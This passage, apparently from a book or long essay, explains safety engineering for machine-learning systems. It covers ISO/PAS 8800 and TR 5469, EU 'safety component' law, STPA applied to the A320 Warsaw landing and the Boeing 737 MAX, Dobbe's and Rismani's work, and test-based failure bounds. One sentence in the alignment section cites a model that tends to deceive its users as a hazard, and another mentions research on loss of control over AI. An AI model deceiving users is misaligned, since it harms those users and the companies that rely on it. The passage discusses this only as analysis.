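
Hazard analysis is done for the whole car, so ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover it. The AI team receives its requirements from the colleagues who did that analysis and refines them until they apply to data and test results. ISO sets out the stages but gives no numbers, so the figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a carmaker is building automatic emergency braking for a human-driven car. The hazard is that the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path. Engineers assign this hazard an ASIL under ISO 26262 and use ISO 21448 to analyse how it could occur without a malfunction.

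The company estimates that drivers overlook a pedestrian in their path once in 100,000 hours of driving. It accepts that the car may fail to brake in one such encounter per 100 million hours, so the system may miss one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. The car has a radar as well as a camera, and the radar fails to recognise one pedestrian in ten. If the two fail independently, the network that processes the camera images may miss one pedestrian in 100. They probably don't fail quite independently, since a child who steps out from behind a van is hard for both to detect, so a careful team would set a stricter limit.

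The network also has to report a pedestrian quickly enough for the car to stop. At 50 km/h the car travels 7 metres during the half-second that the computer and brakes take to respond, then about 14 metres more once the brakes are fully on. With a small margin added, the network must report a pedestrian by the time the car is 25 metres away.

Next, the team has to define the range of inputs for which the requirement holds. It might include adults, children, runners, wheelchair users, people pushing bicycles and people standing still, whether fully visible or half hidden. It might also include daylight, dusk, street lighting, dry weather and rain. Conditions outside the range, such as thick fog, need another protection, for example a message telling the driver that the system is off.

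Per-picture accuracy does not distinguish brief detection errors from sustained ones. A network that processes 20 pictures a second and is right about 99% of them may make isolated mistakes that last a twentieth of a second each and hardly matter, or it may miss one pedestrian in a hundred from first sight to impact. The team should therefore count whole approaches to a pedestrian. An approach fails if the network has not reported the person in, say, three consecutive pictures by the 25-metre mark, and at most one approach in 100 may fail.

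The limit has to hold for each group of pedestrians separately. If people pushing bicycles after dark make up one approach in 200, missing every one of them adds only half a percentage point to the overall failure rate, so the network can still pass. The team also needs a limit on false alarms. A more sensitive network detects more pedestrians but also makes the car brake for shadows, and needless braking causes rear-end collisions. Uber introduced its one-second delay because of the same concern about false alarms.

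The metric then determines what data the team must collect. ISO gives datasets a life cycle of their own, in which engineers:

- analyse which gaps or mistakes in the data would be dangerous, such as labellers overlooking people in dark pictures
- write requirements for the dataset and design it
- collect and label the data
- verify that the dataset meets its requirements
- validate that it suits its purpose
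- maintain it as roads and traffic change

The input range above covers six kinds of pedestrian, three kinds of light, two of weather and two degrees of visibility, which makes 72 combinations. For each combination, the team needs about 300 approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 100. That comes to about 21,600 recorded test approaches, all separate from the training pictures.

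Engineers can review the dataset as they would a written requirement, which partly makes up for the lack of a specification for what counts as a pedestrian. But a team that forgot people pushing bicycles would leave them out of the test data too, so the network would still get an excellent score.

### Architecture, argument and use on the road

Designers can also limit the harm from a network's mistakes. The annex on architecture in ISO's August 2024 draft covers redundancy, such as combining radar with a camera, and protection against "out-of-distribution" data, meaning inputs unlike anything in the training set. A monitor can compare each new image with the training data and signal the car to slow down when the image looks unfamiliar. Such monitors can be wrong too, and the network can still be wrong about an image that looks familiar. The annex also covers calibration. If a well-calibrated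 network assigns 90% confidence to a set of detections, about 90% of them are correct, so the braking software can use the confidence to decide how far to rely on an uncertain detection.

Engineers verify the network alone, then the whole AI system, then the car. ISO distinguishes virtual from physical testing. In a simulator, engineers can simulate a child running into the road 10,000 times without endangering anyone, but a network may respond differently to computer graphics than to real pictures. A separate clause covers the software libraries that developers use to build and train networks, since an error in a library can affect every network made with it.

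ISO concedes that it can't prescribe a safe AI system or development process in detail, because the uses vary too much and the technology changes too fast. It asks instead for an assurance argument for each project, which is essentially a safety case for the AI element. For the pedestrian detector, the team might claim that the network misses at most one person in 100 and that the test data represent real roads, then cite the test results and the dataset review as evidence. The example in the ISO draft also includes "assurance claim points", where the team must justify trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

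Unlike IEC 61508, whose tables list the techniques a SIL 3 program needs, this approach lets the company choose its own thresholds and requires it to argue that they are strict enough. This suits a technology with no comparable record of experience. But one carmaker could settle on one miss in 100 and another on one in 1,000, and an assessor would have to judge their reasons without a figure in the standard for comparison. The result's quality therefore depends heavily on assessors who understand machine learning, and Ladkin's complaint about the shortage of such people on the standards committees applies here too.

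The assurance argument also has to stay true after the car is sold. If electric scooters become common two years later, the network will have to handle people who stand upright and move at 25 km/h, and the old test results will be weak evidence of how well it does so. ISO asks companies to collect data from cars on the road, evaluate new risks and re-examine the argument periodically. If they retrain the network, they have to validate and approve it again before releasing it. Modifications are likely to be routine for a learned component, whereas IEC 61508 treats them as occasional events in the life of a plant.

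### Three roles for AI in safety functions

Outside the car industry, the main guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC observe that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI at all, and that some forbid it. Their report distinguishes three roles for AI, which fit easily on the press from the metal workshop:

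| Role | On the press |
|---|---|
| AI inside a safety function | A network watches for hands and stops the ram |
| AI under the supervision of a conventional safety function | A network controls the speed of the press, and an ordinary light beam stops the ram if a hand comes near |
| AI as a tool for developing a safety function | A network writes or checks the program for the light beam |

Supervising the network with a conventional device, such as a light beam, is the most attractive arrangement where it is possible, because engineers can verify the device by the usual methods and need to prove little about the network. It works when the danger can be expressed as a simple limit, such as a hand crossing a line or a temperature passing 150°C. It doesn't help much with a car in city traffic, where deciding what counts as dangerous requires the same perception that the network provides. An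 AI development tool can be dangerous without running on the machine, if it introduces a fault that the engineers fail to notice.

Existing functional safety methods are enough for some AI. When a known scientific relationship connects inputs and outputs, as between pressure and temperature in a sealed tank, engineers can build a transparent and sufficiently complete model. ISO/IEC accept that engineers can show such a model is compatible with functional safety requirements. This is harder when no such theory exists and the model is limited by the quality of its examples. It is harder still when a system keeps learning in use, because each adjustment moves it further from the version engineers tested, and learning from frequent situations can make it worse at handling rare but critical ones.

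The report covers only protective devices, the middle step in the standards' order of priority. It gives no method for using AI to design a hazard away or to write warnings and instructions for users.

### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 describes AI in a way that does not match real control systems. The report divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge about the task, and an algorithm, which uses the model and inputs to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin calls the model an oracle that the algorithm queries. The report compares the algorithm to an ordinary software library. The algorithm must be correct, but it has no safety role of its own, and engineers can often check it using the methods of IEC 61508.

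His counterexample is adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which neural networks adjusted the commands to the control surfaces, so that a pilot could keep flying normally after losing some of those surfaces. In such a system, sensor data feed a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, and a controller uses that model to command the aircraft. The learned part is in the controller, so it issues commands rather than predictions, and a wrong command can crash the aircraft. An engineer who treated the controller as the "algorithm" and checked it like a software library would overlook the most dangerous part of the system.

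Ladkin's objection depends on what "model" and "algorithm" mean. If the "model" is the network's weights and the "algorithm" is the short routine that multiplies and adds them, the picture fits NASA's controller well, since the routine resembles a library and the weights contain everything that matters for safety. But ISO/IEC do not define "algorithm", and they define an AI model as a representation of a "system, entity, phenomenon, process or data", which allows both this reading and Ladkin's. Ladkin has therefore found a real fault in the document, though a few clear definitions could largely repair it.

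Ladkin also proposes properties that an assessor could examine. A model is accurate if its answers agree with the real world, and traceable if it can supply a chain of reasoning for each answer. Its domain is precise if questions in it have definite answers, as in arithmetic, and vague if they do not, as with whether a medical scan looks normal. An assessor needs to know which questions the model will receive from the rest of the system and whether it answers them accurately. A controller must be accurate on every input within its operating range. He cites research showing that some networks behave differently when developers train them on the same data in a different order. Retraining a network on an unchanged dataset may therefore produce one that needs new testing.

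### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are replacing the report with a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI describes part 2 as guidance in a document also titled *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 contains examples. All three parts use the same three roles for AI. According to BSI, a working group drawn from the AI and functional safety committees is writing the series.

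The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project page. A committee draft is an early stage, when national bodies can still ask for substantial changes.

Kindermann (2025), who runs functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the thinking behind the specifications in a message to the System Safety mailing list, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He observed that an engineer who uses AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why he took the risk, but that engineers might one day have to explain why they did not use it. More immediately, he had seen people put data into a system and cheer when it behaved nicely, and he wanted to ask them about requirements, version control and proof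 that the concept was valid.

### What these documents leave out

Both documents cover bias only briefly, and ISO refers readers to a separate report for more guidance. Some bias is still a safety matter in the engineering sense. If a detector misses dark-skinned pedestrians more often than others, more of them will be injured, and the analysis of the dataset ought to find this. Unfair treatment that injures nobody falls outside the definition of harm, such as a speech system that understands some accents badly when drivers ask for music.

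ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on preventing misuse in the field, and TR 5469 covers foreseeable misuse and inputs designed by an attacker to fool a network. Misuse here means actions like those of the operator with the block of wood, or of a driver who falls asleep because the car seems to be handling the driving. Neither document covers people using an AI system to plan a crime or build a weapon, which is what AI companies usually mean by misuse.

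The largest gap in the standards is general-purpose models. ISO/PAS 8800's method begins with a function of the vehicle, but Habli observed that developers of general-purpose models often avoid naming a purpose. The document covers the principles of "established and well-understood classes" of machine learning and excludes specific guidance on software tools that use AI. An engineer who asks a language model to write braking code therefore has to rely on TR 5469 and its successor for guidance. A carmaker that gives a language model one defined job in a braking system could apply ISO/PAS 8800 to that job, but would have to work out for itself how to test a model whose training data it has probably never seen.

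### "Safety component" in European law

Companies follow all these documents voluntarily, although Ladkin notes that courts treat even purely informative ones as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. In the European Union, the engineering meaning of safety becomes binding largely through the term "safety component". The AI Act uses this term to decide which AI systems in products count as high-risk and so must meet requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

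The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition. A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" may endanger them. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, state that a system solely for user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation or convenience does not fulfil a safety function. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that such products avoid automatic high-risk duties as long as their failure poses no danger.

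The network that watches for hands on the press is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to stop the ram. A network that steers a delivery robot is there for automation, so it qualifies only if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers someone. If it overlooks a child, it has failed in the ordinary sense but has not malfunctioned as ISO 26262 uses the term. The law's definition does not mention functional insufficiency, so a manufacturer could try to argue that the network is not a safety component. A court would probably use the ordinary meaning, because the law's stated aim is to protect health and safety.

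The amendment also postponed the requirements because the standards that companies need to comply with them were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

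Even then, most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars. Vehicles have their own approval law, and the European Commission must take the Act's AI requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under that law. The 2026 amendment extended this arrangement to machinery. Medical devices remain under the Act, but the Commission may waive particular requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection.

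The press therefore comes under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Most machinery makers can assess their own products, but the European Parliament lists six categories that need an outside assessor. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* adds that machines containing such systems are also in the high-risk group, and says the wording covers AI, although the term does not appear. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" describes a network whose maker fixes the weights before sale, as the maker of a hand-detecting camera normally would.

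The European Union has also instructed the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to eighteen months, a press maker may therefore have to submit its machine-learning camera to an outside assessor while the law still has no requirements specific to AI.

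## System safety: accidents in which nothing breaks

Hazards that arise without a malfunction are much older than machine learning. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Airliners slow down partly with thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards. Opening them in the air could be disastrous, so the A320's software kept them locked until the weight on the landing gear showed that the aircraft was on the ground. Each main leg had to carry 6.3 tonnes before the reversers would unlock, according to Thomas (2018). The aircraft touched down on one side first, and the reversers stayed locked for nine seconds. By then the aircraft was more than halfway along the runway. The wheels were also skimming over the water, which delayed the brakes. The aircraft ran off the end and two people died.

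The software did exactly what its designers had specified. Airbus's remedy was to change the specification, lowering the threshold from 6.3 tonnes to 2.

### Safety as an emergent property

Nancy Leveson, also at MIT, set out a general theory of accidents built around cases like this one in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She starts by criticising how engineers usually analyse complicated machines. They divide the machine into parts, estimate how often each fails, and combine the estimates, as in the calculation for the resin plant.

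The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions under which engineers can soundly analyze a system by studying its parts separately and combining the results. The parts must work independently and behave the same alone as they do together. They must have no feedback loops or other indirect effects on each other, and engineers must be able to study their interactions two at a time. Weight meets these conditions, so engineers can weigh the pieces of a machine separately and add up the results. Older electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting the conditions for safety analysis. Software makes them less realistic because it lets designers connect far more parts in more complicated ways.

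Leveson and Thomas give a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the ferry sailed, the rental cars on board moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them and nobody could drive them ashore. An inspector who tested the cars and the ferry separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

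Leveson's central claim is that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way parts interact. Keeping a system safe is therefore a problem of keeping the parts and their interactions within limits, which Leveson calls control. Air traffic control does this for airliners, which could collide even in perfect condition if every airline chose its own routes and landing times. Leveson uses "control" broadly to include physical barriers, maintenance procedures, training, insurance and law.

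The two views of accidents lead to different remedies. If accidents come from failures, the remedy is more reliable parts or backup parts. At Warsaw, though, a second set of weight sensors would have given the same readings as the first, and more reliable software would still have locked the reversers.

### The parts of STAMP

Leveson's model is called STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its main terms are easy to apply to the Warsaw landing:

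| Term | Meaning | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Something that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable | Deaths, injuries and a wrecked aircraft |
| Hazard | A system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions | The aircraft does not slow down enough after landing |
| Safety constraint | A condition the system must meet to prevent a hazard | The aircraft must slow down at a sufficient rate soon after touchdown |
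| Control action | A command from a controller to whatever it controls | Unlock the thrust reversers |
| Feedback | Information that returns to the controller | The weight on each landing-gear leg |
| Process model | The controller's internal picture of what it controls | "In the air" |
| Control structure | All the controllers in the system and the links between them | Software, pilots, airline, manufacturer and regulators |

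A controller acts on its process model, which is its representation of the world. Many accidents in which nothing breaks happen because this model is wrong, as it was for nine seconds at Warsaw. Engineers usually call a human controller's process model a mental model.

"Hazard" has a narrower meaning in STAMP than in ISO/IEC Guide 51. Under the guide, the moving ram of the press is a hazard. In STAMP, a hazard must be a state that the system should never enter. A press has to move its ram to do its job, so the hazard would be the ram coming down while a hand is under it. "Loss" is broader than the guide's "harm" because it can include a failed mission, leaked data or a damaged reputation.

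### STPA on the Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to apply STAMP before an accident, and a companion method called CAST to investigate accidents afterwards. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates STPA's four steps. Two of these aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor for the angle. On both flights that sensor read too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should have done nothing.

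In the first step of STPA, analysts agree on the losses to prevent and identify the hazards that could lead to them. For an aircraft, one hazard is coming too close to the ground in flight. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that the aircraft must keep a safe distance from the ground. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage. An analyst who writes "sensor failure" as the hazard will look for ways a sensor can fail and may overlook other causes of a crash.

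The second step is to draw the control structure, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. MCAS and the pilots both command the stabiliser. Boeing influences the pilots through manuals and training requirements, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has authority over Boeing. The diagram shows who can give which commands and what information they have when they do, but a command's presence in the diagram does not mean it will be obeyed.

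In the third step, analysts take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways, which for the MCAS command to lower the nose might look like this:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | MCAS does nothing when the aircraft is close to a stall |
| The controller gives the command | MCAS lowers the nose when the angle of attack is normal |
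| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS lowers the nose only after the wing has stalled |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | MCAS keeps lowering the nose after the angle has returned to normal |

Each entry has to state a context, because MCAS is designed to lower the nose, and doing so is unsafe only in some contexts. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but that claim applies only to the classification, and analysts still have to think of the contexts themselves.

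The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could occur, and how a safe action could fail to take effect. MCAS might lower the nose at the wrong time because its only sensor is wrong and nothing checks the reading. The pilots might raise the nose correctly and still lose control, because MCAS was designed to start again five seconds after they stopped if the reading was still high. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS lowered the nose and the pilots raised it again 21 times, according to Embedded Artistry's *What can software organizations learn from the Boeing 737 MAX saga*. These scenarios suggest new requirements, such as comparing two sensors and limiting how often MCAS can act. Boeing made both changes before the aircraft returned to service.

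The case is a less clear example than Warsaw because a sensor did give a false reading. Conventional failure analysis can also identify dependence on a single sensor, and the textbook remedy is to add a second. The software's behavior is stronger evidence for Leveson's view, because it met the requirements, and those requirements turned one false reading into a repeated command that the crew had to counteract.

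### From the cockpit to the regulator

STAMP treats the people and organisations above the software as controllers too, each with a process model that can be wrong. On the MAX there were errors at every level:

| Controller | Process model | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The angle of attack is dangerously high | The angle was normal and the sensor was wrong |
| Lion Air pilots | No knowledge of MCAS | MCAS was repeatedly lowering the nose |
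| Boeing | Pilots who have never heard of MCAS will quickly correct a malfunction | The crews could not regain control |
| FAA | An incomplete account of MCAS | Boeing had withheld important information |

The last two rows draw on an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of a US House committee. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five factors they found, starting with pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, which led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that Boeing withheld information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and that Boeing employees did some of the certification work for the FAA. In STAMP's terms, the FAA relied on Boeing, the company it was supposed to control, for feedback.

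Commercial pressure is hard to fit into a chain of failures because it isn't an event and has no failure rate. In a control structure, it explains why several controllers acted as they did. For example, a company that wants to sell an aircraft as a familiar 737 has a reason to leave new software out of the manual, and that omission leaves pilots with an incomplete mental model of the aircraft.

A 2024 MIT thesis by Rodrigo Rose, *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, used CAST to examine why the official safety assessment had missed these interactions. It found that aviation's guidance did little to bring human factors into safety assessment or to help engineers identify their own assumptions. The guidance was also poorly suited to analyzing accidents that involve no failure and causes that feed back on each other.

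Rose's slides (2024) give an example of circular causes. The guidance lets engineers combine a failure with an operational event, such as the aircraft being outside its normal range of flight, if the two are independent. But an unwanted MCAS command can itself push the aircraft outside that range, so treating the two as independent underestimates the danger, as it does when an alarm and a shutdown system share one thermometer.

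Rose then applied STPA to the same systems and found that it addressed all four weaknesses. But Leveson supervised the thesis, and anyone analysing the MAX in 2024 already knew about the crashes. Leveson and Thomas report better evidence from comparisons in which analysts had not been told about an accident. In some of these, only STPA found the accident's cause. They also report that STPA found every scenario that older methods did, and more, at lower cost. These are claims by the method's developers, so independent trials are valuable.

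Experts from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the UN's aviation agency and NASA tried STPA on real systems for the FAA's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024). Other industries use the method too. A list of publications from MIT PSAS, the university's group for this work, includes a 2025 analysis of semi-automatic driving on a Japanese high-speed line. In one scenario, a train departs while an undetected passenger stands between the train and the platform doors, even though no component is at fault.

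### Dobbe's lessons for AI

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, carried Leveson's ideas over to AI. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes seven lessons from her book and gives each an application:

| Leveson's lesson | Application to AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, and not only in the model |
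| Accidents involve the whole system of people and technology | Set limits on where and how people may use the model |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Add protections that work when the model is wrong, because training only makes bad outputs rarer |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings | Design the system so that people can notice and correct its mistakes |
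| Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe | Work out what the software must never do before building it |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Use audits, incident investigations and reporting systems to detect the drift |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Make it safe for staff to report problems |

Predictive policing illustrates the first lesson. Suppose developers adjust a crime prediction model until its outputs pass a statistical fairness test. Officers still decide how to use the predictions, and if they already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there. Those arrests become training data for the next version of the model. Analysing the parts separately misses this kind of feedback loop, and no adjustment to the first model removes it.

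Dobbe also says that any controller must have goals and safety constraints, be able to affect the process it controls, receive enough feedback to know the state of that process, and contain an adequate model of it. He applies this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. The scores affected the families but were based on illegitimate data. The system had no model of what a false accusation does to a household, and no safety constraints to protect families from one. Many fell into debt and some lost their homes.

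An accuracy test could have counted the false accusations, but it would not have shown that wrongly accused families had little chance of getting the errors corrected, which is what made each error so destructive. Dobbe warns, though, that AI's flexibility makes it hard to write good process models and constraints for it. He suggests that the method may be most useful for deciding whether to use AI at all.

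### Hazard analysis of an image generator

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tested whether safety engineering methods work on a product not usually considered safety-critical. They studied how professional artists use text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. To learn how such products work, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated the models.

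They compared STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts go through each step of a process and list the ways it could go wrong. They score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The team applied both methods, unaltered, to three stages of the product's life:

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
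|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker using the product for a storyboard | 11 | 9 |

Using both methods, the team found a problem that it had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the product could fail to recognise words that artists from those groups use.

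STPA was better at finding problems between teams. The staff responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send them to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. The product team might also keep adjusting the image model without seeing the output filter's results, because another team designed the filter. No test of the model would reveal either problem.

These results show that STPA can produce useful findings about an AI product, but they are weak evidence that it is better than FMEA. The lead author ran both methods, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they describe the analyses as illustrations. Nobody has checked how many of the predicted problems occur in practice. The team also could not find a good way to analyse the inside of the image model.

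### Adapting the method to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, asked how far STPA has to change for AI. They applied it to three systems:

- a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis
- a Canadian project in which a learning algorithm sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in the loop
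- text-to-image models for storyboards, which the 2023 study had already covered

The four steps stayed largely the same, and a guideline called PHASE collects the changes. In the first step, PHASE expands the list of losses to include privacy, autonomy and creativity. It also draws the system's boundaries around processes such as collecting data, because developers can control those much better than what a model learns.

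In the second step, PHASE allows a component's role to change. The sepsis model is an adviser if doctors may ignore its alarms, but it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, even though its code is the same. The third step needed little change. In the fourth, PHASE adds scenarios in which a model's capabilities change faster than its safeguards because of retraining, updates or wider use. Its developers call this kind of scenario unique to AI, but Leveson had already warned that systems drift towards higher risk. The new element is mainly that a central component can change its behaviour while everything around it looks the same.

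Their best argument for studying the whole system also comes from the sepsis model. An audit of the model alone could correctly find its accuracy and fairness acceptable even though the hospital still has a hazard. A baby could die because the model missed a case and the doctor ordered the blood test too late, having trusted the model too much or misunderstood what an alarm meant.

STPA describes every relationship in terms of commands and feedback, and the paper acknowledges that this suits a pump better than colleagues who make a decision together. The results also depend on the analysts, who may leave out whatever they prefer not to examine. The paper suggests having several analysts work separately and compare their lists. None of the three systems was an AI agent that carries out long tasks on its own, though other researchers have since used STPA to study loss of control over AI.

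### Alignment and benchmark scores as component properties

AI developers usually present evidence about a model, such as that it is "aligned", meaning that training has made it behave as its developers intend, or that it scores well on a safety benchmark. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) classify both as properties of a component. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) They accept that responsible design requires such properties, but argue that these cannot establish safety by themselves. They view filters and other guardrails the same way.

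According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS's successful record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. But the tanker's version compared two sensors and the MAX's version relied on one, so the tanker's record was poor evidence about the MAX, even though the software had the same name and purpose.

The same can happen with models that behave as intended. Suppose a hospital uses one model to order drugs and another to cancel duplicate orders. A nurse thinks an order was lost and enters it again. The second model finds two identical orders and cancels one, just as the pharmacy rejects the other because the drug is out of stock, so the patient gets nothing. Both models are aligned and would pass any test of their own task. The fault is the lack of communication between the pharmacy and the second model.

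Alignment still matters to system safety because, in STAMP, a controller's goals and process model are among the main causes of unsafe control actions. When a general-purpose model is the controller, these are what alignment research studies. A model that tends to deceive its users is a hazard in almost every product that contains it, so one good study of the model can help thousands of companies, though each must still analyse its own product. Kroll and colleagues' argument about what a benchmark can establish is sound, and it doesn't depend on their more contested view that talk of existential risk from AI distracts from real harms.

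### Doubts about the method

Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP, but they also ask whether it suits systems that are "specified inductively" (by examples). In the fourth step of STPA, an engineer can read the rule that triggers the MCAS software and see that it depends on one sensor. A neural network has no such rule, so an analyst can write "the network wrongly classifies the object" as a cause but can say little about why that happens.

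Analysts can work around the network by controlling its input data and the actions its output can trigger, which is roughly what PHASE does. This is reasonable for the sepsis model, a fairly simple calculation within a system that includes a doctor, a laboratory and a hospital. It is less satisfactory when one large model handles perception, planning and action. The control structure may then consist mostly of a single component whose inner workings nobody can examine, and the analysis depends on alignment and interpretability research to supply the missing detail.

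Kroll and colleagues also worry that people will treat a passed analysis as proof of safety. Any STAMP model leaves things out, and its conclusions hold only within the boundary the analysts drew. They think more detail makes the danger worse, presumably because a diagram with 200 carefully labelled arrows looks complete. A company could also do the analysis as a formality, with no intention of delaying a launch over the results. The same criticism applies to most safety paperwork, but STPA is somewhat more exposed to it because it has no pass mark, so "we have done an STPA" may mean anything from ten hours' work to a year's.

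Researchers have also long disagreed about whether adding controls makes a complex system safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that added safeguards can cause new accidents by making such systems more complicated. MCAS, which Boeing added to keep the aircraft away from a stall, seems to support him. Leveson replies, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that new controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and check them against it. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it can reduce both risk and complexity.

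### The missing probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is, so the steering engineer who needs an ASIL and the plant manager who needs a SIL have to use other methods to get them. A regulator who has decided how many deaths a year are tolerable also needs another method to estimate whether a system stays within that limit.

Leveson replies that the numbers are often unknowable. Leveson and Thomas argue that people and software, unlike valves, do not fail in a statistical pattern. They also cite the Boeing 787 airliner, whose manufacturer had calculated that a lithium-ion battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, when about 50 of the aircraft were in service, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. If each aircraft flew 12 hours a day, the fleet would have logged about 8,400 hours in those two weeks. At the predicted rate, the chance of two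 such events in that time would have been less than one in a million.

STPA analysts therefore consider the worst case. They keep an unsafe control action in the analysis even if it seems unlikely or a backup exists, since the backup may fail or may not suit the situation. This protects against the common mistake of assigning a tiny probability to an awkward scenario and then ignoring it. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly to a fault in MCAS had a similar effect.

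However, the battery example supports a weaker conclusion than Leveson's. It shows that one estimate was badly wrong, and a battery is hardware, for which failure rates ought to work best. Better testing might have produced a better estimate. Refusing to estimate also makes it harder for engineers with 47 unsafe control actions and a limited budget to decide which to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas let them rank the results by how serious the losses would be. Aviation's software guidance takes a similar approach, and both ignore how often a scenario could occur.

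Engineers can use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate probabilities for the parts whose failures are well documented, such as valves and sensors. For the learned parts, they need another source of evidence.

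## How much evidence a claim of safety needs

The obvious way to get evidence for a safety claim is to run a learned component many times, count its failures and estimate how often it will fail in use. This works well when failures are fairly common, but safety standards call for failure rates so low that confirming them would take an impossible amount of testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n passes and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would give such a good result less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies:

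(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n after n trials without a failure. This is why the pedestrian detector needed 300 test approaches for each combination of conditions. A network that misses one pedestrian in 100 has a 5% chance of completing 300 approaches without a miss. The rule also works for time, so the bound after t hours without a failure is about 3/t per hour. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the tester needs over 50% more testing to establish the same bound.

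A SIL 4 function in constant use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and the product would be obsolete by then.

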